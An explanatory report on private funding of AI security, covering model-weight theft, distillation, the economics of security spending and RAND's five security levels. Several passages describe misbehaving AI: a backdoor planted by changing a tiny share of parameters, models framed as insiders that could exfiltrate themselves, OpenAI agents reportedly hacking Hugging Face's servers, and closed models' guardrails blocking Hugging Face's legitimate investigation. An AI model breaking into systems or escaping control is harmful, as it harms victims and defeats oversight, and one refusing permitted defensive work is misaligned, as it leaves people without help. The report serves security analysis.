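# Private funding of AI security research, model evaluations and protective standards

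## Model weights, the threats to them and the private funders of their protection

Private funding of AI security comes from foundations, individual donors, companies and investors rather than governments. It pays for protecting frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, against theft and sabotage. The same kinds of funder also pay outside organisations to test what these models can do, and pay people to draft security standards for the companies that build them. Much of the protective work concerns the models' weights.

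### What a thief gains from a copy

A developer trains a model by feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers improve. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote a study of how to protect weights, described them in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* as a very long series of numbers, sometimes trillions, that holds everything the model has learned. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, but they can be copied like any other file, leaving the original in place.

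That study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the non-profit research organisation RAND, explains why the file is worth so much. Building a comparable model from nothing requires paying for compute (processing power), a vast dataset and a good deal of algorithmic research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit) and enough compute to run it. RAND thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word. At that price, the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens.

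Those figures date from 2024 and describe models that newer ones have long since overtaken. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a closed model, which its developer keeps on its own servers, costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, refer to billions of dollars in research and development behind the weights, presumably because they count more than the training of one model. A successful thief avoids nearly all of that spending, but does not get the staff and methods that will produce the next model.

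Theft also ends the developer's control over how a model is used. While a model runs only on its maker's servers, the maker can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had banned users whose activity could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The maker has none of these controls when a thief runs the model on their own machines. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said a thief can also remove the safety training.

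*Securing AI from exfiltration*, from the newsletter multipliercg, lists the outcomes it considers most important to avoid: a terrorist uses an unguarded model to create a bioweapon, a hostile state uses one to entrench totalitarian rule, or a well-resourced thief lets a stolen model improve itself until nobody can control it. It gives no probabilities for these fears. The terrorist case seems the least direct, since the group would have to steal the model from a frontier developer or get it from someone who had.

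The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that ranked among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The absence of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence of security than it seems. A skilled intruder can copy weights without altering anything, as SecurityWeek noted, so the victim may never find out, and a company that does find out has reasons to keep quiet.

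### Other things worth stealing, and sabotage

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make training cheaper or models better, may be worth more than any single set of weights. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), stolen weights give immediate use of one model, while a stolen insight can improve every model that whoever obtains it trains afterwards. But using an insight takes much more compute, data and engineering skill than using stolen weights. The study cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

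Insights are also far harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a small number of servers, and its security team has some chance of noticing when terabytes of data start leaving its network. An insight may be only a few lines of pseudocode. Participants in a workshop for the study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could leak through a chat at a party. RAND pointed out that a model's architecture is hard to protect for similar reasons, because it is small and many engineers need to know it. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they don't fully control who has access to it.

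A rival can also imitate a model using its outputs, by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale since 2024. According to Anthropic, as reported by Just Security, three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Securing the data centre does not prevent distillation, because rivals gain access through customer accounts. The imitation is usually inferior, though. TechRepublic's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’* notes that distillation can reproduce a model's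 visible behaviour but miss the safeguards behind it, so a copy that does well in a demonstration may fail under unusual or hostile prompts.

An attacker may also want to sabotage a model rather than steal it. Thiergart argued that sabotage becomes the greater worry if China catches up with the United States, because a country with equally good models has little reason to steal its rival's. It would have a strong reason to slow its rival down once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, since losing a few weeks might then decide the race. This forecast depends on how fast automated research turns out to be.

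The technical side of sabotage is easier to demonstrate. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. The experiment used models that anyone can download. An attacker targeting a closed model would first have to break in and gain the ability to alter files.

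One way to steal model weights is through a company's employees. In April 2026, US senators wrote to nine AI companies asking how they vet staff and how many Chinese nationals have privileged access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

### Published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall the copies or stop their owners from removing the safeguards. RAND concluded that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Weight protection therefore concerns closed models and unreleased ones, including those that a developer means to publish after it finishes testing them.

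Once a model is published, only its authenticity remains worth protecting. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance that Help Net Security summarises, advise users to check a cryptographic signature to confirm that their file matches the one the developer published.

Funding the protection of a closed model's weights achieves little if a free open-weight model can do nearly everything the closed one can. Moonshot AI says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best American models overall but beats some of them at particular tasks, CBS News reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judges closed models more capable on average. Protecting closed weights therefore still has value, but how much depends on the size of their lead, which could shrink within the lifetime of a long research grant.

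### Four kinds of work under one name

In the narrow sense, AI security means protecting AI models, code and data against theft, tampering and misuse by attackers or insiders. Gekker and colleagues, like many funders, use the term more broadly, so a donor who gives to "AI security" may be paying for any of four different things.

**Research on better defences** includes work on confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area of its own hardware, and on a tamper-resistant module that would hold the weights and never release them in full.

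**AI for defence** means using AI models to make other organisations' software more secure, by finding flaws in existing code or writing new code with fewer of them. This may greatly benefit hospitals and power companies, but it protects model weights only in so far as AI developers use the same software.

**Model evaluations** are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. They provide information that a company or government still has to act on. They matter for security spending because a model that could help an amateur attack a power grid needs stronger protection than one that couldn't.

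**Standards** specify the security controls (individual required safeguards, such as two-person approval for an action) a developer should have. A standard can exist well before the technology it calls for. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to approved chips. The standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips.

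A funder choosing among these projects can draw on expert ratings collected by Gekker and colleagues. Fourteen people at a workshop scored possible projects for importance, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance and the tamper-resistant module eighth, but neither reached the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness but did not reach the top ten for importance. This is roughly what one would expect, since writing a document takes less effort than designing hardware. The panel was small, however, and "cost" in its scoring meant effort, difficulty of coordination and how much others were already doing, so the ranking does not show what a project would cost in dollars.

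### Where security and safety meet

AI safety is closely related to AI security, and many people move between the two fields. Safety work tries to stop a model from causing harm, whether by pursuing aims its developers did not intend or by helping a user do something dangerous. Security work tries to protect the model from adversaries who want to steal, alter or abuse it. Success in one does not ensure success in the other. A developer might guard its weights perfectly and still have a model that deceives its staff, and a well-behaved model can become dangerous a day after somebody steals it.

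They overlap where the model itself is the adversary. Thiergart wants developers to treat advanced models as a new type of insider threat, one that could copy itself out of a data centre or take control of it. Defences against spies would then also help contain the model. She does not think any containment would hold a superintelligent system permanently, but she thinks it would give people time to find something better.

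The overlap occurred in practice in 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was both an ordinary break-in at Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to control its own systems. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with its investigation because the safety guardrails on leading closed models blocked the work as a suspected attack.

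### Who pays, and how

Frontier developers pay for their own security teams but have less reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. Outside funders aim to fund that protection, and they differ mainly in what they want in return.

An independent foundation spends an endowment or a founder's gifts on goals set by its board, and normally sells nothing in the field it supports. Individual donors can move faster and need not explain themselves or even give their names. A company that funds outside research, often an AI developer or a cloud provider, knows the problems firsthand, but the findings may be about the company itself. A company-linked foundation is a separate legal body, but its independence depends on who appoints its board and whether its wealth consists of the company's shares. An industry body spends its member companies' fees on problems they share, while investors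 want a financial return.

The means of payment matter as much as the payer.

| Instrument | What it buys | What the funder can ask in return |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Staff time and equipment for a project or an organisation | Progress reports, and spending that follows the agreed budget |
| Request for proposals (a public call for applications) | A choice of projects on subjects the funder has named | Applications that fit those subjects and a common format |
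| Pooled fund (several donors, one selection process) | A share in a larger set of grants | A say in the fund's aims, seldom in each award |
| Prize | A result, whoever achieves it | Proof that the entry meets the published criteria |
| Usage credits (prepaid use of models or computers) | Experiments that would otherwise cost cash | Use on the provider's own systems and under its terms |
| Bug bounty | Reports of particular flaws | Evidence that the flaw is real, and silence until the company fixes it |
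| Equity investment | Part-ownership of a company | Financial information, often a board seat, and a share of any profit |

A request for proposals is a way to find recipients, who usually then receive a grant. The larger difference is that grant-makers pay whether or not the research works, while prizes and bounties pay only for success, which leaves the risk of failure with the researcher. Prizes and bounties suit well-defined problems and people who can afford to work unpaid for a while, but they will not get a secure data centre built.

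Equity funding is also limited because start-ups need customers. Only a handful of companies own frontier weights, while thousands use AI products and worry about them. Aim Security, for example, raised $18 million to secure its customers' use of AI applications, according to a SecurityWeek headline. That work does little to protect frontier model weights.

Ownership also gives people a stake in what the field recommends. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models and audits security for AI developers and governments. Two of its co-founders, who hold equity in it, helped write *AI Security Priorities*, which calls for more security testing, auditing protocols and standards. Gekker and colleagues disclose that these recommendations match Irregular's services and could enlarge its market. RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosure before judging the paper. The co-founders' financial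 interest does not make the recommendations wrong, and people who know how to break into AI companies are likely to work for firms that sell security testing.

Research funded by gifts raises a similar question about influence, which is easier to judge when the donors are disclosed. The funding statement in RAND's 2024 study of model weights credits "gifts from RAND supporters" but names none of them. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to a full list of donors and state that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. That assurance is RAND's own, but readers can at least check the list for donors who might have wanted a particular answer.

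## Why AI developers may spend too little on security, and what outside money can change

A developer whose model weights are stolen loses part of its lead over rivals. If the thief then uses the model to attack a power grid, most of the damage falls on people who had no say in how well the developer guarded the weights. Economists call such damage to outsiders an externality. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warned that externalities may lead private firms to invest less in cybersecurity than would be best for society, even if the firms act rationally.

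### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) works out how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The potential loss, L, is the loss that a breach would cause multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. The information's vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. Without new spending, the firm therefore expects to lose vL.

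Spending an amount z lowers the probability of a breach from v to S(z). Each extra dollar helps, but by less than the one before, and no finite sum brings the probability to zero. The firm chooses z to minimise its remaining expected loss plus the cost of the security:

S(z)L + z

It should keep spending while another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar, and stop when the two are equal. Turning that rule into figures requires a formula for S. The simplest one in the paper is:

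S(z) = v / (az + 1)

Here a measures how much protection a dollar buys. Spending 1/a halves the probability of a breach, so if a is 0.01 per $1 million, the first $100 million halves it. The best amount to spend is then:

z* = (√(vaL) − 1) / a

If vaL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing.

In the paper's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of formulas, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL. With the simple formula above, the limit is 25%, so a firm that expects to lose $1 billion should spend at most $250 million to prevent it. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every formula that meets their general conditions.

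In one of the two families, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm does best not to protect it. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its divisions, when so many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much. Algorithmic insights may be similar, since many engineers have to know them. A developer could then rationally guard its weights but do little to protect its insights, even if it would lose more from a leaked insight than from leaked weights.

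### An example with invented numbers

Suppose somebody is certain to try to steal a developer's weights, and the attempt has a 20% chance of success if the developer spends nothing on security (v = 0.2). Let a be 0.01 per $1 million. A successful theft would cost society $50 billion, of which the developer would bear $5 billion. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

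For the developer, vaL is 0.2 × 0.01 × 5,000, or 10. The formula gives spending of about $216 million, which lowers the probability of a breach to 6.3%. The developer stops there because the last dollar spent reduces its expected losses by exactly one dollar, even though that dollar reduces society's expected losses by ten dollars.

In 2015 Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the model to include losses that fall on others. In the example, this means replacing the developer's $5 billion loss with the full $50 billion. The best amount to spend then rises to $900 million, and the probability of a breach falls to 2%. Raising spending from $216 million to $900 million would cut society's expected loss from about $3.2 billion to $1 billion, but the developer would spend another $684 million to reduce its own expected loss by less than a third of that.

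### What different kinds of outside money would do

Now suppose that a foundation gives the developer $50 million for its own security. The developer still wants $216 million of security in total, because the 217th million is worth no more to it than before. It therefore cuts its own contribution to $166 million, and the probability of a breach stays at 6.3%. The grant has crowded out money that the developer would have spent anyway, so the foundation has in effect given $50 million to the developer's shareholders.

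A much larger grant would have some effect, but a small one for the money. If the foundation gave $300 million, the developer would contribute nothing, so security spending would rise by only $84 million and the probability would fall to 5%.

A grant fully crowds out a developer's own security spending only if it pays for things the developer would have bought anyway. A grant for something the developer would never have paid for, such as publishing the results of a break-in test so that rivals can learn from them, adds to total security spending.

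Research works differently because it changes a. If better tools double a to 0.02, the developer cuts its spending from $216 million to about $174 million, yet the probability of a breach still falls to 4.5%. The probability would have fallen to 3.8% had the developer kept spending $216 million, so some of the benefit goes to the developer as savings. Better tools can also increase spending. A smaller developer with only $1 billion to lose would raise its budget from $41 million to $50 million, because security that was barely worth buying now brings a larger return.

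A funder could also offer to pay half of the developer's security spending, or a government could make the developer liable for another $5 billion of the damage. Either would bring the probability to the same 4.5%, but under the liability rule the developer would pay for all of the security itself.

| Change | Developer pays ($ million) | Funder pays towards the developer's security ($ million) | Probability of a breach |
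|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216 | 0 | 6.3% |
| $50 million grant | 166 | 50 | 6.3% |
| Research that doubles a | 174 | 0, plus the cost of the research | 4.5% |
| Funder pays half of all security spending | 174 | 174 | 4.5% |
| Liability that doubles the developer's loss | 347 | 0 | 4.5% |

The main reason for a funder to prefer shared research to subsidising a developer is that research has to succeed only once for every developer to be able to use the result. Matching the developer's spending costs the funder $174 million at one company, and the funder would have to pay again at the next.

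It also helps explain why developers might not pay for the research themselves. Doubling a is worth about $135 million to the developer in the example, counting both its lower spending and its lower expected loss. If the research costs $300 million, no single developer of this kind will fund it. Five such developers would together gain about $676 million, but each would rather let the others pay. They could share the cost through an industry body, or an outside funder could pay for it.

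Society would gain far more, about $970 million for each developer that used the tools. By that estimate, even a project with a one-in-ten chance of success would be worth up to $97 million. But the doubling is an assumption, and attackers improve too. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress think tank, Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who need evaluations and approvals first. Some research may only keep security from falling.

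Standards can have a similar effect to research, but only if companies follow them. A company that uses a tested list of security controls wastes less money on measures that don't work, so each dollar buys more protection.

### Where the assumptions fail

Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses, and frontier weights could involve both. They assume a risk-neutral firm, which regards a 2% chance of losing $50 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, and Gordon and Loeb note that the best amount to spend rises with risk aversion, which would make the $900 million in the example too low. The developer's own loss, L, is also limited, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

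These models also assume the threat is fixed. A foreign intelligence service that meets stronger security may bribe an employee instead, or target another company. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extended both the original model and the 2015 version to allow for attacks that move elsewhere. If several developers have similar AI models, a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded one, so one developer's spending may protect that developer and do almost nothing for the public. This is another argument for shared research, provided the least secure company adopts the results.

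Nobody knows the formula for S either. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If a were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the developer in the example should spend nothing, while society would want it to spend about $2.2 billion. The lower value of a may be more accurate for defence against the most capable states, where a small improvement achieves little. A foundation can therefore use the example to judge the direction of an intervention's effect, but not to decide how much to give.

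The smooth curve is another simplification, because some protection, such as a new data centre, comes only in large pieces. Gordon and Loeb's result depends on there being no such fixed costs. If a facility ended the risk completely and replaced all other security spending, the developer would pay at most $532 million for it, which is its present spending plus its remaining expected loss. Society should be willing to pay up to $3.4 billion. Nevo thinks that full-scale facilities able to resist the most capable states would cost tens of billions of dollars, and that even one highly secure AI data centre is unlikely without government support. Private donors can pay for designs and prototypes of parts, but they could hardly pay for a whole facility.

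The model's most important omission may be time. It counts only the money spent on security, but security also slows research when engineers have to wait for approval or work on isolated machines. If every dollar spent on security also caused a dollar's worth of delay, the developer would spend about $124 million on security instead of $216 million, and the probability of a breach would rise to 8.9%.

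Much of the harm from delay comes from falling behind competitors. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage unless other leading companies do the same. A standard that they all followed would remove part of that disadvantage, since it would slow them all down. Research can also help by making security controls less inconvenient. Nevo proposes developing strong protections now and leaving open when to deploy them. This avoids slowing companies down in the meantime, but the protections do nothing until they are deployed, and there may not be enough time to install them in an emergency.

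### Do developers already have reason enough?

Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their most valuable property, so an obvious objection is that they hardly need outsiders to tell them to do it. The developer in the example has such an incentive, which is why it spends $216 million unprompted.

If the developer's own loss were $25 billion instead of $5 billion, and the loss to everyone else were still $45 billion, the developer would spend about $607 million on security and bring the probability of a breach down to 2.8%. The best amount for society as a whole would be about $1.08 billion, which would bring the probability down to 1.7%. The gap is much smaller than before, so the objection is a serious one, but it would be decisive only if the developer bore nearly all of the damage.

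AI developers may spend too little on security because a breach may do little harm to their own business. A developer whose model weights are stolen still has its own copy, and a foreign government that steals them may never compete for its customers. Nevo gives the example of a backdoor that a foreign adversary plants for use in wartime, which does not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime.

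Nevo also points to what companies had publicly promised when he wrote. Google DeepMind planned only the second-lowest of RAND's five security levels for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo says this level would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These promises suggest underinvestment, but companies may do more than they promise, so we cannot infer from them how good the companies' defences were.

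If the objection is right, it counts mainly against giving money to developers. A company that already guards its secrets carefully is the most likely to take a security grant and cut its own security budget by the same amount, but it would still benefit from shared research.

### The objection from open-weight models

If anyone can soon download an equally good model, protecting a model from theft only delays others' access to its capabilities. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI put this delay at four months, the average time by which the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January on Epoch's index of general capability. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

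*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent and slightly shorter estimate. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first publicly available closed model to reach its score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

As a rough illustration using the model, suppose that the losses in the original example build up evenly over a year and that an equally good open-weight model appears after four months. Preventing the theft then saves only a third as much. The best level of security spending for society falls from $900 million to about $477 million. But the developer also has less to protect, so its spending falls from $216 million to about $83 million. The objection justifies a smaller security budget, but the developer still spends too little.

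Four months may also understate the thief's advantage. Epoch and Raschka count from the day a closed model becomes available, but a thief could take it before release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public benchmarks show. Its data are imperfect, and by its own account some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open-weight models badly.

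The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking, one of the abilities that security officials worry about most. Another Epoch study, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months. On 70 separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February. In simulated attacks on whole networks the gap was about seven months, though the institute considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer scenarios. The overall gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so the trend favours the objection.

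The value of a few months depends on how defenders use them. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic says these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also had strong cyberattack abilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison deserves some caution.

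If a thief had published the weights of Mythos Preview in the first week, the defenders would have lost most of their head start. Once GLM-5.3 was available to everyone, keeping Mythos Preview away from ordinary criminals mattered much less. A delay of this length is useful against software flaws, which a company can often fix in days or weeks. It probably helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences take longer to prepare.

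Open-weight models do little to weaken the case for preventing sabotage. A backdoor in a closed model that a hospital or ministry relies on is just as dangerous when an equally good free model exists. A ten-year research programme can still be useful even if open models lag closed ones by only four months, since better defences would protect each new model.

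## RAND's five security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which rank defences by the attackers they should stop. The scale is meant to give AI companies and governments a common language for discussing how much security a developer needs, which depends on who might try to steal its weights. Measures that stop an amateur with a free hacking tool would hardly slow a foreign intelligence service, but the stronger measures needed against an intelligence service would severely disrupt a company that only had to worry about amateurs.

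### How RAND built the scale

RAND (2024) relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, including eight as senior security staff, and another four had worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The team also read academic papers, official guidance, commercial security reports and press accounts of break-ins.

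More than half of the experts had inside knowledge of frontier AI companies, so they understood how researchers use weights, which an outsider could easily get wrong. But many of the experts judging which defences were reasonable also worked for companies that would have to pay for them.

The team first sorted attackers into five categories according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then listed the ways an attacker might get at the weights, estimated each category's chance of success with each method, and drew up a set of defences against each category.

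| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget (up to) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
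| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion |

The categories describe operations, so the same intelligence service might run a standard operation against one company and a top-priority operation against another. Nevo and colleagues thought that the leading cyber powers could each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. States also have advantages that the budgets leave out, such as legal cover, access to communications networks and hacking infrastructure built up over decades.

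RAND puts insiders in the same category as crime syndicates because stopping either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. Insiders have far less money and skill, but they start with access that a syndicate would have to gain.

### The 38 routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting out-of-date software to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that attackers had used it successfully, if several experts testified to secret uses, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

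Many attack routes are mundane. The break-in at LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. Some equipment is also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The scores for each route run from 1, which means up to a 20% chance of success, to 5, which means more than 80%. Each step between them covers another 20 percentage points. These are nine of the 38 rows:

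| Route | Amateur | Professional opportunist | Syndicate or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that lacks available updates | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having many unknown flaws ready to use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
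| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a trained agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading signals that hardware leaks, such as radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on RAND's draft scores and discussed them at in-person workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are the team's estimates of the central opinion, not true averages. RAND disregarded views that evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a route was infeasible for a group that had already used it several times.

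Each score is the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. For a route that attacks a particular defence, RAND assumed the company had that defence. Success means making real progress towards the weights, though several obstacles may remain. The 4 for bribery therefore does not mean that a crime syndicate has a 60% to 80% chance of stealing a frontier model.

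In the full table, amateurs score above 1 on ten routes. A top-priority state operation scores above 1 on all 38 and reaches 5 on 20, including all five that use bribery, extortion and other pressure on people or organisations. A company that plans only for criminals could easily overlook the nine routes on which only states score above 1. The report's text gives the number of these routes as eight, and its summary gives it as about a dozen.

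### From SL1 to SL5

RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack route that the defence blocks. It then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

**SL1** should stop amateurs. Its measures include multifactor authentication, basic encryption of the weights and software updates within about two weeks. Modern cloud services provide much of this. RAND advised companies at this level to buy standard security products rather than build their own, because home-made ones are more likely to add flaws than to remove them.

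**SL2** should stop professional hackers who are looking for easy targets. The company keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, staff log in with hardware security keys, and an accredited outside firm tries to break in before the company considers the system secure. These measures are common, but applying them everywhere is difficult, and a single neglected system can let an attacker in.

**SL3** should stop crime syndicates and insiders. The company keeps the weights on dedicated machines and employs at least two dozen security staff, or 5% of its workforce if that is more. It has two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

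**SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers. At this level, the most critical protections have to be in specialised hardware, because RAND doesn't trust software or general-purpose machines with them. The AI company uses confidential computing, maintains four independent security layers and has about 100 security staff, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of state-level hacking. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the required security review because they depend on so much outside code.

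**SL5** should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside special tamper-resistant hardware. They have eight independent layers of security and protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. If a critical system breaks down, the company accepts the interruption rather than connect an outside device to repair it. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as likely to stop the attackers they are meant for, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

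Exceptional protection in one area does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A company could meet every SL4 requirement for its main data centre and still have a forgotten copy of its model stolen from a research server.

### A bribed researcher at each level

A spy who offers a researcher money to help copy the weights can disguise the offer. RAND points out that the spy can pose as anyone and choose a story to suit the target. A researcher who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear of a plan to slow it down, while another might accept a fee for trying out a new product.

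At SL1, a researcher who works with the weights can easily copy them. The company limits access to relevant groups of employees and records which account opened the weights, but it trusts staff to keep sensitive files on company systems. If the file was copied, the company may later work out whose account was used.

At SL2, a company is more likely to catch a thief because it tracks copies of the weights on its network and keeps access records that nobody can edit. But the whole development team may still have access to the weights. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders and considers them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

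The largest change comes at SL3, where even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. They work through a narrow interface that the security team has approved, on a server that runs any code but releases little data, or in an isolated room that no storage device may leave. For the server, RAND suggests limiting each researcher to one gigabyte of output a month. A single researcher would need about 83 years to copy out a one-terabyte model at that rate.

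Theft could take less time than that, because a compressed or partial copy may be good enough. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, which reduces the time to about eight years. Fifty researchers using their full allowances together would then need only two months. Companies therefore need a much tighter limit on total output as well as the individual allowance, and RAND suggests less than 1% of the weights' size per year.

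SL3 also makes it harder to recruit the researcher unnoticed. The company checks everyone's background, screens people with access every six months and trains employees to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of stealing data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. No more than 20 people can copy the weights, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

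At SL4, the company enforces the output limit physically, for instance with cables too slow to carry the weights out in a useful time. Phones stay outside the protected area, and one or two people cannot enter it without further approval. Changes to the code that controls access wait at least 24 hours, so that two corrupt engineers cannot propose and approve one overnight before anyone else sees it. People with direct access go through a programme as strict as the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons.

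At SL5, somebody supervises every visit, and several people must approve any information that leaves the isolated network. If the company uses the special hardware instead, the device has no function for releasing the weights, so a bribed researcher cannot hand them over. The company also gives personal protection to people who handle sensitive material, in case the briber turns to threats.

At every level, the researcher could still sell a description of the security system or an algorithmic insight. The description would help with a later attack, so RAND wants companies to treat such details as secret from SL4 upwards. No limit on a server's output would stop the researcher from passing on the insight.

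### What RAND recommended in 2024

RAND named eight urgent priorities for frontier AI companies:

- write a security plan aimed at preventing theft of the weights;
- keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems;
- reduce the number of people with access;
- make the interfaces to the weights harder to use for copying;
- set up programmes against insider threats;
- build several layers of defence;
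- hire skilled outsiders to attack the system as a real adversary would;
- adopt confidential computing.

*Securing AI Model Weights* estimated that companies could complete most of the measures it listed within about a year if they made them a priority, and said that they had not yet done so comprehensively. The list is roughly the core of SL3, plus confidential computing from SL4. Confidential computing had overwhelming support among the experts but was not ready for production use. The versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against physical attacks.

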